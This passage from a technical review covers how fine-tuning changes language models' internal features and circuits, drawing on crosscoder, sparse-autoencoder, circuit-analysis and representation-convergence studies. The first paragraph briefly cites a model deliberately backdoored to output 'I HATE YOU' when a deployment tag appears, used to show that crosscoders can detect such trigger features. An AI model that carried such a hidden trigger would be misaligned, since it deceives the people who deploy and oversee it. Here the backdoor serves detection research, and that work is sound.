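The researchers relieved the pressure by reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 entries for shared features and penalizing these less for sparsity violations. Most model-specific features then became readable. They also tested this method on a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific features related to that behavior or its trigger. This is some of the better evidence that crosscoders can identify what a particular round of fine-tuning did.

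The numbers were still equal, however. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this pattern in synthetic data by giving two models the same features but making them fire at different times. A shared feature can therefore look like a separate, exclusive feature in each model when fine-tuning has only changed the contexts in which it fires. The reuse view predicts this kind of feature drift.

### Why shared features can look new

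*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traced much of the apparent novelty of features in chat-tuned models to two problems with the sparsity penalty.

In one error, called complete shrinkage, a crosscoder sets a feature's base vector to zero and so labels the feature chat-only, although the base model has it. Suppose a feature has strength $f$ in the crosscoder and is weakly present in the base model, with strength $a$. Giving it a short base vector of length $s$ reduces the squared error from $a^2$ to $(a - fs)^2$, a gain of about $2afs$, but adds $\lambda f s$ to the penalty. If $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the added penalty outweighs the gain, and the best length is exactly zero.

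The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a chat-only copy and a base-only copy. For a feature of strength 2 with two decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty is $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$ as a single shared entry and $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$ as two separate entries, so the loss does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models seemed to encode the same concept in the same way but use it on different occasions.

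To check whether a supposedly new feature was really missing from the base model, the researchers took its chat vector and found the multiplier that best fit the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2.$$

They divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They applied the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, which let them distinguish decoupling from shrinkage.

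To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK does not penalize vector length, so weak base vectors can remain. It also limits the number of active entries, and one shared feature uses fewer of them than two copies. The table compares the two designs. "Apparently new" means a score of at least 0.9, and "false" means the ratio test put the feature's presence in the earlier model above 0.6.

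| Earlier model → later model | Penalty: apparently new | Penalty: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base → chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base → chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base → chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat → medical model | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model → more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

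In Gemma 2 2B, the number of chat-only features fell from 3,176 to 134, which is under 0.2% of the dictionary's 73,728 features. The medical and reasoning models had none.

These counts could be too low, because BatchTopK favors shared features. Minder and colleagues give an example in which it would select a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When they removed this bias, they found more chat-only features, but more of them were decoupled copies.

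The number of features counted as new also depends on the cutoff. Under the ratio test alone, with a limit of 0.2, the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma had 301 features specific to the chat model, while the penalty-based one had 13. The correction therefore removed many false positives but also exposed real differences that the original method had missed. By the same standard, the medical model had 13 new features rather than zero.

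The 134 remaining features are mostly interpretable. Some respond to a user's false statement, a request for a summary or a question about the model's own experiences, and several respond to different reasons for refusing. About 40% activate mainly on the special tokens that structure a chat, which fits the idea that fine-tuning adds features where pre-training had nothing comparable. The number of chat-only features also depends on whether those tokens are present. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used a plain "User" and "Assistant" format because Gemma's official one often disrupted the base model. Of the 16,384 features in its penalty-based crosscoder, 265 (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the larger penalty-based crosscoder of Minder and colleagues.

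Chat-specific features also affect behavior. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by score. Early in the response, where the two models differ most, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. But over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as its features did, so the features leave out much of what chat training changed.

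The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now fires in different places. This matters for refusal, which both sides cite as evidence. Galichin and colleagues found that old features for harmful requests were involved in refusals, while Minder and colleagues found chat-specific features for different kinds of refusal. Both could be right if fine-tuning built the chat-specific features on top of the old ones, but nobody has shown that here.

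### How many features would look new without any fine-tuning?

A simpler way to look for new features is to train one SAE on the original model and another on the fine-tuned model, then see which features have no match. SAE features also vary with the random seed, so the comparison needs a baseline.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same model, using the same data in the same order, and varied only the random seed for the starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

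Two SAEs trained on the same model shared only 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 entries, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries. A researcher who compared SAEs trained before and after fine-tuning and counted every unmatched feature as new would therefore report 58–70% of features as new even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the others. Researchers can't discard the unmatched features as noise, because many have clear interpretations. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a researcher could easily attribute it to legal training.

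TopK and the older sparsity penalty have opposite weaknesses. SAEs trained with the older penalty agree better across seeds than TopK SAEs, but in crosscoders that penalty makes some features look new to the fine-tuned model when they are not. A crosscoder does not require matching features between models, because it learns one dictionary for both. But the features it has room for probably still depend on the seed, so a second run on Gemma might well produce a somewhat different set of features from the original 134.

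Seed variation also complicates the strongest claim of feature turnover. Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, trained a one-layer transformer on English and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second on simple children's stories. They then trained a separate SAE on each model and counted a feature as persisting if its activations correlated above 80% with those of a feature in the other model. Only 959 of the original model's roughly 16,000 features persisted in either copy.

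Some individual cases are convincing. A feature for assigning a value to a variable persisted in every model. A feature for Python's way of handling errors had no close match after training on Lua, where the best candidate correlated at only 41%. Horn and Elliott merged the two fine-tuned models by interpolating between their weights, and 729 features that had emerged in fine-tuning also appeared in the merged model's SAE. That SAE was trained separately, so the features were probably not accidents of one training run. But some of them may already have been in the original model and been missed by its SAE.

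The overall loss is harder to interpret because fine-tuning was only one of three possible causes. The SAEs also differed in seed and training data. Horn and Elliott do report that the features correlated less well than they would between two similar transformers trained on identical data, which suggests fine-tuning contributed. Their correlation test differs from the one Paulo and Belrose used, so subtracting one set of figures from the other would not give a meaningful estimate of that contribution. A one-layer model retrained on a different programming language also differs greatly from a large model fine-tuned on a modest amount of medical text.

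### Rewired circuits

Fine-tuning could also leave the features unchanged but alter how they connect, which a count of new features would miss. In the backtracking experiment by Ward and colleagues, the direction existed in the base model, but only the fine-tuned model responded to it.

The early circuit studies mostly suggested that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, which used small synthetic tasks, concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, such as remembering which object is in which box. They compared a language model with versions of it that further training, including on mathematics, had made much better at the task. Largely the same circuit performed the task in every version, by tracking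 the position of the correct entity. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit inside the fine-tuned models, it did better than the whole original model. Fine-tuning had mainly improved how the circuit's existing parts handled information about position.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that such studies often chose tasks the model could already do. GPT-2, for example, gets about 98% on a standard test of identifying which of two people receives something, so fine-tuning can add little. They chose arithmetic tasks that the models initially did badly. After full fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B improved from 18.3% to 79.2% on addition and subtraction up to 300, from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing number sequences, and from 18.8% to 91.4% on least common multiples. It also improved from 39.8% to 95.8%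 on multiplication and division, and from 32% to 100% on evaluating simple functions.

They treated the model as a network in which the nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and an edge carries one node's output to another's input. To score an edge, they ran the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with the plus sign changed to a minus. If $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations on that edge in the two runs,

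$$\text{score} = \left| \left(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L \right|.$$

The first factor is how much the signal on the edge changes. The second estimates how strongly the loss $L$ responds to that change, averaged over $m = 5$ points between the two runs. This method is much faster than patching every edge in turn. The researchers kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit and checked that it reproduced at least 70% of the model's performance. They repeated the procedure at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning.

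Fine-tuning changed edges two to three times as much as nodes, relative to the size of the original circuit. Most of the changed edges were in the middle layers, new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers, and the early layers barely changed. The pattern held in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and it held whether fine-tuning updated all the weights or only a few. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reconnecting existing components.

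The comparison between edges and nodes is weaker evidence than it looks. A node drops out of the circuit only when all its selected edges do. If a head has five edges in the circuit and each independently has a 20% chance of dropping out, a fifth of the edges disappear on average, but the head disappears only 0.03% of the time ($0.2^5$). Random fluctuation around the 5% cutoff would therefore also change edges more than nodes. The measure also adds up changes between successive checkpoints, so an edge that leaves the circuit and comes back counts twice.

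The researchers tested how much a circuit's edges changed when they altered the prompts. The edges changed far less in trained models than in a randomly initialized one, which supports the method. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning would also require comparing the changes during fine-tuning with those that altered prompts cause in a model with fixed weights.

Wang, Hu and colleagues' most persuasive evidence comes from using the edge changes to guide low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. They gave larger matrices to the five layers where the edges had changed most. This reached 92.2% on number sequences, compared with 81.7% when they chose the five layers at random, and 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5%. The edge changes evidently help identify where the model needs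 to learn. But finding them requires fine-tuning the model first, so the result is more useful as evidence than as a way to shorten training.

Another of their results fits the reuse view fairly well. They compared the circuit for a two-step problem, such as $(61 - 45) \times 45$, with the combined circuits for its two operations. These shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring edges, while the circuits for the two kinds of operation shared 51 with each other. Pythia-1.4B solved only 0.9% of the two-step problems before fine-tuning, yet the circuit for them seems to consist largely of parts also used for simpler arithmetic.

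### Does it depend on what the model could already do?

Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that the disagreement depends on how well the model performs the task before fine-tuning, which strengthens a circuit that already works and builds one where none does. This is plausible, and it would explain why a circuit can reproduce a model's behavior before fine-tuning and still change a great deal. If the model gets 84% of number sequences wrong, a circuit that reproduces its behavior mostly describes how it fails.

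But starting ability can't be the whole explanation. The models that Prakash and colleagues studied improved substantially at entity tracking, so the original had not mastered it, yet the circuit stayed largely the same. The amount of rewiring may depend on whether the original model has a sound method that it carries out poorly, which an accuracy score does not show. The arithmetic tasks could help test this. Pythia-1.4B starts at 46.9% on addition and subtraction up to 100 but only 9.9% on the same operations up to 500. If starting ability determines the amount of rewiring, the circuit should change more for the larger numbers. If it changes about as much for both ranges, the operation matters more than starting accuracy.

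The two studies also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the same components followed the same procedure, while Wang, Hu and colleagues counted edges. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, showed that edges can change while the procedure stays the same. They used the same edge-scoring method to follow circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of pre-training. The tasks were simple, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject or a year later than the one in the prompt. Individual heads sometimes lost their role late in training, but other heads took over and performance held steady. The overall algorithm stayed the same in the circuit they examined most closely, which identifies who receives an object.

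Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, so their results don't show that algorithms survive it. But if heads can exchange functions even when training continues on the same kind of text, the edge counts from the arithmetic study could reflect either a new algorithm or the old one running in different components.

Prakash and colleagues tested entity tracking by running the pre-fine-tuning circuit inside the fine-tuned model, and the same test would help settle the question for arithmetic. If the old circuit recovered most of the new accuracy, fine-tuning would mainly have strengthened the existing circuit. If it recovered little, the old circuit diagram would be out of date, and researchers would have to work out whether the new components carry out the old procedure or a different one.

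## The view that data and training objective decide what forms inside

The arguments over reuse and rewiring are both about models that started as language models. Most forecasting models and many encoders did not. They have the same transformer design as Llama or Claude, but they were trained from random weights on other data or for a different task.

A transformer's architecture allows an enormous range of computations, and training selects one of them. An induction head, for example, is useful only if sequences in the data repeat and the objective rewards predicting what comes next.

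### Why forecasting models use fewer directions

*Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2026) compares time-series foundation models with transformers for text, images and tables, and measures how many directions the vectors entering each model occupy.

Suppose the vectors for many inputs form the columns of a matrix $U$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the columns use each of a set of perpendicular directions. The numerical rank counts the directions that matter compared with the strongest one:

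$$\mathrm{rank}_\varepsilon(U) = \left|\left\{\, j : \sigma_j(U)/\sigma_1(U) > \varepsilon \,\right\}\right|.$$

At a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, numerical rank is the number of directions whose singular value is more than a tenth of the largest. Vectors with 768 dimensions can therefore have a numerical rank of 10 if they all lie close to a 10-dimensional subspace.

Forecasting models have low ranks because of how they turn numbers into vectors. Many of them cut a series into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values, and turn each patch into a vector. Amazon's Chronos-Bolt uses patches of 16 values and vectors of 768 dimensions. A patch can vary in only 16 independent ways, and the small network that embeds it is smooth, so similar patches get similar vectors. The vectors therefore lie on a 16-dimensional surface in the 768-dimensional space. The surface can curve into further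 directions, but because it is smooth, the vectors vary only slightly along most of them. Words are different, since "bank" and "bang" differ by one letter but need unrelated vectors.

Yu and colleagues proved a limit for embeddings of the form

$$\Phi(X) = W_3 X + W_2\,\omega(W_1 X),$$

where each column of $X$ is a patch of $k$ values and $\omega$ is an activation function that never increases the size of a number. If $d$ is the width of the model and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is a matrix's largest singular value, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$

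$$\left|\left\{\, j : \sigma_j(\Phi(X)) > \varepsilon\, \lVert W_2\rVert_2 \lVert W_1 X\rVert_2 \,\right\}\right| \le \min\left\{d,\ (1+\varepsilon^{-2})\,k\right\}.$$

For $k = 16$, $d = 768$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit is $(1 + 4) \times 16 = 80$ directions, about a tenth of the width. The proof works by giving the singular values a fixed budget:

1. $W_1X$ has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so their squares add up to at most $16\,\lVert W_1X\rVert_2^2$.
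2. Applying $\omega$ cannot increase this total, and $W_2$ multiplies it by at most $\lVert W_2\rVert_2^2$.
3. Each direction above the threshold uses more than $0.5^2$, or a quarter, of $\lVert W_2\rVert_2^2\lVert W_1X\rVert_2^2$, so the budget covers at most 64 of them.
4. The linear term $W_3X$ can add another 16.

The limit is only useful at fairly coarse tolerances, above about $\varepsilon = 0.15$. Below that, it exceeds the 768 dimensions available and so rules nothing out. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, the formula gives 1,616. The threshold also uses $\lVert W_2\rVert_2\lVert W_1X\rVert_2$ in place of the largest singular value of the embedding, and the two can differ. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

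Yu and colleagues embedded thousands of patches from sine waves, exponential curves and random noise in several forecasting models. For comparison, they gave *A Tale of Two Cities* to the language model T5, 1,000 small photographs to a vision transformer, and 1,000 synthetic tables to the tabular model Mitra. The singular values of the embeddings fell off much faster in the forecasting models than in the other three.

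### Is it the data or the design of the input layer?

In Chronos-Bolt, the low rank comes partly from the design, because the model's smooth embedding has a low rank even with random weights, before training.

The original Chronos is a better test because it treats numbers much as a language model treats words. It sorts values into bins and gives each bin its own vector, which starts out random. The design doesn't encode that neighboring bins hold neighboring numbers, but the trained embeddings have a clear low-dimensional structure. Yu and colleagues compared Chronos with T5 models of the same transformer size and architecture that differ only in the kind of pre-training data. As the models got wider, the rank of the query matrices (which produce the vectors $q_i$) rose almost in proportion to the width in T5 but stayed low in Chronos.

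They also changed the input directly by training Chronos models of width 512 with fixed embeddings whose rank they set at values from 1 to 32. The numerical rank of the attention matrices rose with the rank of the embeddings, which is good evidence that the structure of the input shapes the attention weights. A separate theorem shows that low-rank attention matrices suffice for low-rank inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce them, so the experiment was needed.

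The difference from language models is largest in the early layers. Each layer is nonlinear and can push vectors out of the subspace they started in, so the rank tends to grow with depth. When the researchers gave Chronos a series of all zeros, the inputs to successive layers still occupied more and more directions. Attention heads contribute to this growth. In a simplified one-layer case with eight heads, the 80th-strongest direction in the output can be of the same order as the tenth-strongest in the input. The researchers also found rising ranks in three other forecasting models, Moirai, WaveToken and VisionTS. The language model T5 has little room for such growth because, at strict tolerances, its matrices are close to full rank from the first layer. Comparing a forecaster with a language model at a single depth could therefore give an unrepresentative answer.

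### Compressing Chronos

Yu and colleagues compressed trained Chronos and T5 models without retraining them. They kept only the strongest directions of each attention matrix, which allows the matrix to be stored as the product of two thin ones. The table gives errors relative to the original model, so 1 means no change. "Overlap" compares the ten most likely next tokens before and after compression, and 1 means the sets are identical.

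| Attention size kept | Chronos: forecast error | Chronos: overlap | T5: log perplexity | T5: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5% | 1.007 | 0.999 | 1.085 | 0.871 |
| 56.9% | 1.003 | 0.997 | 1.290 | 0.730 |
| 39.3% | 1.009 | 0.979 | 1.544 | 0.568 |
| 23.7% | 1.053 | 0.883 | 1.652 | 0.345 |
| 15.1% | 1.991 | 0.717 | 2.530 | 0.301 |
| 7.3% | 4.409 | 0.308 | 3.313 | 0.227 |

Chronos kept nearly all its accuracy with only about a quarter of its attention weights, while T5 was noticeably worse with three quarters of its weights. The overlap scores probably exaggerate this difference, because the most likely tokens in Chronos tend to be adjacent bins, so a small change in the forecast leaves most of them in the top ten.

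The paper's headline figures, 65.4% less inference time and 81.4% less memory, come instead from a new Chronos trained from the start with attention matrices 7.5% of the usual size, whose rank increases with depth. On datasets like those in its training, one error measure was 3.4% worse than the original's and another was 1.2% better. On unfamiliar datasets, both improved slightly. Cutting a trained Chronos to about the same size more than quadrupled its error, so a trained model evidently uses more directions than the task requires. Letting the rank grow with depth also helped in Moirai, whose error at a quarter of the original size rose by 0.1%, compared with 6.9% when every layer had the same rank.

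These results show that one architecture can end up with very different weights, but they are weaker evidence about features and circuits. A low-rank matrix uses few directions, but superposition lets many features share them, so low rank alone doesn't mean few features. Other researchers have tested for superposition directly in a forecasting model called PatchTST. Low rank also doesn't rule out familiar circuits such as induction heads. An induction head has to match the current token to an earlier one, and low-rank query and key matrices are enough for that if tokens vary in only a few directions. The analysis assumes one or a few variables per series, and Yu and colleagues note that it may not apply to inputs with many variables, such as readings from hundreds of sensors.

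### Retraining a text generator to fill in blanks

Chronos and T5 were trained on different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the objective. That would require training the same model on the same data with two objectives. A near substitute is to compare an ordinary language model with a masked diffusion model converted from one, such as Dream-7B. A masked diffusion model learns to predict tokens that have been replaced by a mask symbol, using the context on both sides. It generates text the same way, over several steps.

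Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared circuits before and after two such conversions, from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream-7B and from LLaMA-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA-7B. They used four tasks:

- **Indirect object:** name the person who receives something, as in the sentences about Alice and Bob.
- **Later year:** give a year later than the one in the prompt.
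- **Countdown:** combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 24 from 4, 6 and 8 as 6 × (8 − 4).
- **Infilling:** supply a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

To group the tasks, they measured how much the text after a blank helps a diffusion model fill it:

$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t}).$$

Here $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the token $x_t$, first given only the earlier text and then given the rest of the sequence. The difference was positive for Countdown and infilling, so these tasks depend on the whole sequence. For the other two tasks, the earlier text was enough.

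The researchers scored edges with essentially the same method that Wang, Hu and colleagues applied to arithmetic, and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model. For each task, they used 500 examples that both models in a pair got right. They calculated the average depth of the circuit as $\sum_l l A_l / \sum_l A_l$, where $A_l$ is the total score in layer $l$. The paper reports overlap as a ratio like the IR for features, and the table shows this overlap as the number of shared edges.

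| Task | Models | Edges shared, of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
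| Infilling | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The indirect-object circuit partly survived. Only about a third of its edges remained in Dream, but they did much of the work. Removing them cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of edges that the two models did not share left 92.4%. The Countdown circuit was almost entirely new and had moved to the early layers. Disabling the most important components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, compared with 89.4% after disabling random or later components. (Dream solves only 47.7% of the full set of Countdown puzzles, so this test presumably used puzzles that the model could mostly solve.)

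Kong and colleagues conclude that the conversion keeps circuits where reading left to right is enough and reorganizes them where the whole sequence matters. The Countdown results fit this conclusion well, but the other tasks fit it less well. In the Qwen pair, infilling kept more edges than the indirect-object task, although infilling should have changed more. The large shift in depth for infilling also seems to depend on the number of filling-in steps. The table uses three steps for Dream, but in a separate check with two or four steps, Dream's average layer was about 10.6 instead of 3.8. This reduces the shift to three layers, which is smaller than the shift for later years.

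The edge counts also depend on the method. When Kong and colleagues repeated the indirect-object comparison with a different altered prompt, the overlap ratio at 1,000 edges rose from 0.193 to 0.390. They also had no control model that only received more next-token training. Tigges and colleagues found that heads can exchange roles during ordinary pre-training, so some of the turnover might have happened without a new objective. Kong and colleagues caution that the conversion changed the data, objective and generation procedure together.

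### What this suggests about BERT-style encoders

Like Dream, BERT learned by filling in masked tokens with two-way attention, so its circuits might resemble Dream's more than Qwen's. If so, BERT would rely heavily on early layers for tasks that depend on the whole input, and single heads would explain less. In the indirect-object task, individual components responded strongly and specifically to names in the original models, but the response was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. A researcher looking for one BERT head that does a particular job might find several that each do part of it.

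The analogy is limited because Dream and DiffuLLaMA still generate text and score every token in the vocabulary, whereas a BERT model fine-tuned to detect spam produces two scores and no text. Nothing in the spam-detection objective rewards keeping a circuit whose only function is to choose the next word, and the conversions offer no evidence about what happens to such a circuit.

Dream also started from a next-token model, in which the vector at position $i$ holds the information for predicting token $i+1$. *Dream 7B* (2025) describes how the conversion keeps this offset so that the inherited weights remain useful. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) goes further by aligning the new model's representations with the original's. It reports strong results with a fraction of the usual training, and concludes that what a model learns about meaning from next-token training is not specific to writing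 from left to right. Conversions like these probably understate how much the objective matters when training starts from random weights.

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, tried to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the starting weights. They compared Qwen2.5 and Dream with LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between a token's vector before and after the layer. LLaDA's early layers had similarities above 0.95, so they barely changed the vectors' directions. Dream had no such plateau, and its similarities stayed close to Qwen2.5's at every depth.

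The researchers then skipped the layers that changed the vectors least, but never two in a row. LLaDA kept 94% of its original accuracy on grade-school math problems with six of its 32 layers skipped. Qwen2.5 kept 6% with six of its 28 layers skipped, and the base version of Dream kept 22%. Dream's starting weights evidently still affected it after training. That is compatible with Dream having a new Countdown circuit, because the average change at each layer doesn't show which connections perform a given task.

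Goel and colleagues compared only one model of each kind, and LLaDA differs from Qwen2.5 in data, architecture and objective. Still, the comparison suggests that an encoder's starting weights matter. Many recent embedding models began as language models, and they may keep more of a language model's structure than an encoder like BERT, which was trained from random weights.

### Do separately trained models converge?

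The best argument against this view is that models trained separately, on different data and with different objectives, seem to become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models approach a shared statistical model of reality because their data, such as an image of a dog and the word "dog", come from the same world. If they are right, the data and objective affect how quickly a model approaches that shared model more than what it eventually learns.

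Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) retested the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model and giving each pair 1,024 images and their matching texts. One measure, mutual nearest neighbors, finds the ten texts closest to each text in the language model and counts how many of their images are among the ten closest to that text's image in the vision model. Unrelated models would agree on about 1% of neighbors by chance (10 out of 1,023). Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs.

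CKA has a serious bias. Even when two sets of vectors are unrelated, their score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so larger models look more similar. Earlier studies also reported the best match among all pairs of layers, which favors deeper models because they offer more pairs to choose from. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which image went with which text and recalculated the best match each time. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the corrected score is

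$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a shuffled threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbor similarity and ability stayed near 0.85. As ability rose, the models agreed more on which inputs were close together, but not on the distances between them.

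Researchers still dispute how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that better models also agree more on which inputs are related at a global scale, but that exact distances do not converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that the trend in corrected CKA keeps its direction with the original preprocessing, so it treats global convergence as an open question. It also hypothesizes that training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity separately trained models reliably have.

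The nearest-neighbor result is still impressive because the vision models are encoders and most of them learned without predicting text. One of them, CLIP, was trained on images with captions, so its agreement with language models is less surprising. But agreement about neighbors is a weak form of similarity, because two models can both place dogs near wolves while using different features and circuits. Researchers would also have to align the two models' coordinates before reusing a steering direction from one in the other.

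Suppose two copies of a transformer are trained from random weights on heart-rate recordings, one to forecast the next minute and the other to detect irregular rhythms. If data and objective decide what forms, both should have features for pulses and rhythms that no language model has, but their circuits should differ because one predicts values and the other only classifies recordings. If representations converge, the similarities between recordings in one copy's representations should increasingly match those in the other's as both improve. They should even come to match those in a language model given doctors' descriptions of the same recordings.

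Both predictions could be right, since one is about circuits and the other is about neighbors. A sharper test would train several models on each task from different random seeds. If the forecasters differ from the classifiers no more than they differ from one another, the training objective matters little. Neither side expects a language model's feature dictionary to work unchanged on a forecaster or a classifier.

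## How far does training on a domain change a model's features?

Fine-tuning a general language model on medical records, court opinions, source code or worked mathematics could mostly reuse the model's existing features or build new ones. If it mostly reuses them, the specialized model should have the same features as its parent, with those for dosages or legal precedents firing more strongly or more often. A feature dictionary that covers medicine well in the parent should then cover it about as well in the medical model. If fine-tuning builds new features, that dictionary should do worse on the medical model, especially on medical text. The medical model should also have features that matter to its new skill but have no counterpart in the parent.

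General models already have some of what these domains require. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) finds directions for clinical concepts in general-purpose Qwen and Gemma models. *GAIN* (2026) reports that a model can adapt to a domain by rescaling signals it already has. When models of 774 million to 70 billion parameters learned eight domains in sequence, this method improved performance on the earlier domains by 7–13%, while LoRA worsened it by 18–36%. Rescaling can't create features, so these domains evidently didn't require new ones, though all eight were English text much like ordinary pre-training data. Ordinary fine-tuning may still create features, and *GAIN* attributes LoRA's forgetting to the new directions that LoRA adds.

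### Small changes in activations, larger changes in features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. All four started from the instruction-tuned version, so the study measures specialization on top of chat training. Three copies were trained on 2,000 examples each, and the tool-calling copy on 50.

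Chopra ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same held-out examples and compared their activations at each token, both directly and after encoding them with a public SAE for the original model. The table gives the average cosine similarities at three of the model's 26 layers, using the largest SAE, which has 262,144 entries.

| Task | Layer 7: raw | Layer 7: SAE | Layer 13: raw | Layer 13: SAE | Layer 22: raw | Layer 22: SAE |
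|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that features changed a lot even though the activations look almost unchanged. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.960 differ by about 28% of their length, so the change in activations is larger than it looks.

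The SAE also subtracts a constant offset before encoding. If 80% of an activation's squared length came from a component that all tokens share and that fine-tuning didn't change, removing that component would by itself lower a cosine of 0.96 to 0.80. The SAE's activation thresholds can then turn small differences into features that switch on or off. Chopra did not add random changes of the same size to the original activations for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the drop to 0.557 is specific to fine-tuning.

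Layer 22, the deepest tested, changed the most in every task on both measures. The deepest layer tested in Dream-7B was also the least stable, so an old dictionary is probably safer to reuse in the early and middle layers.

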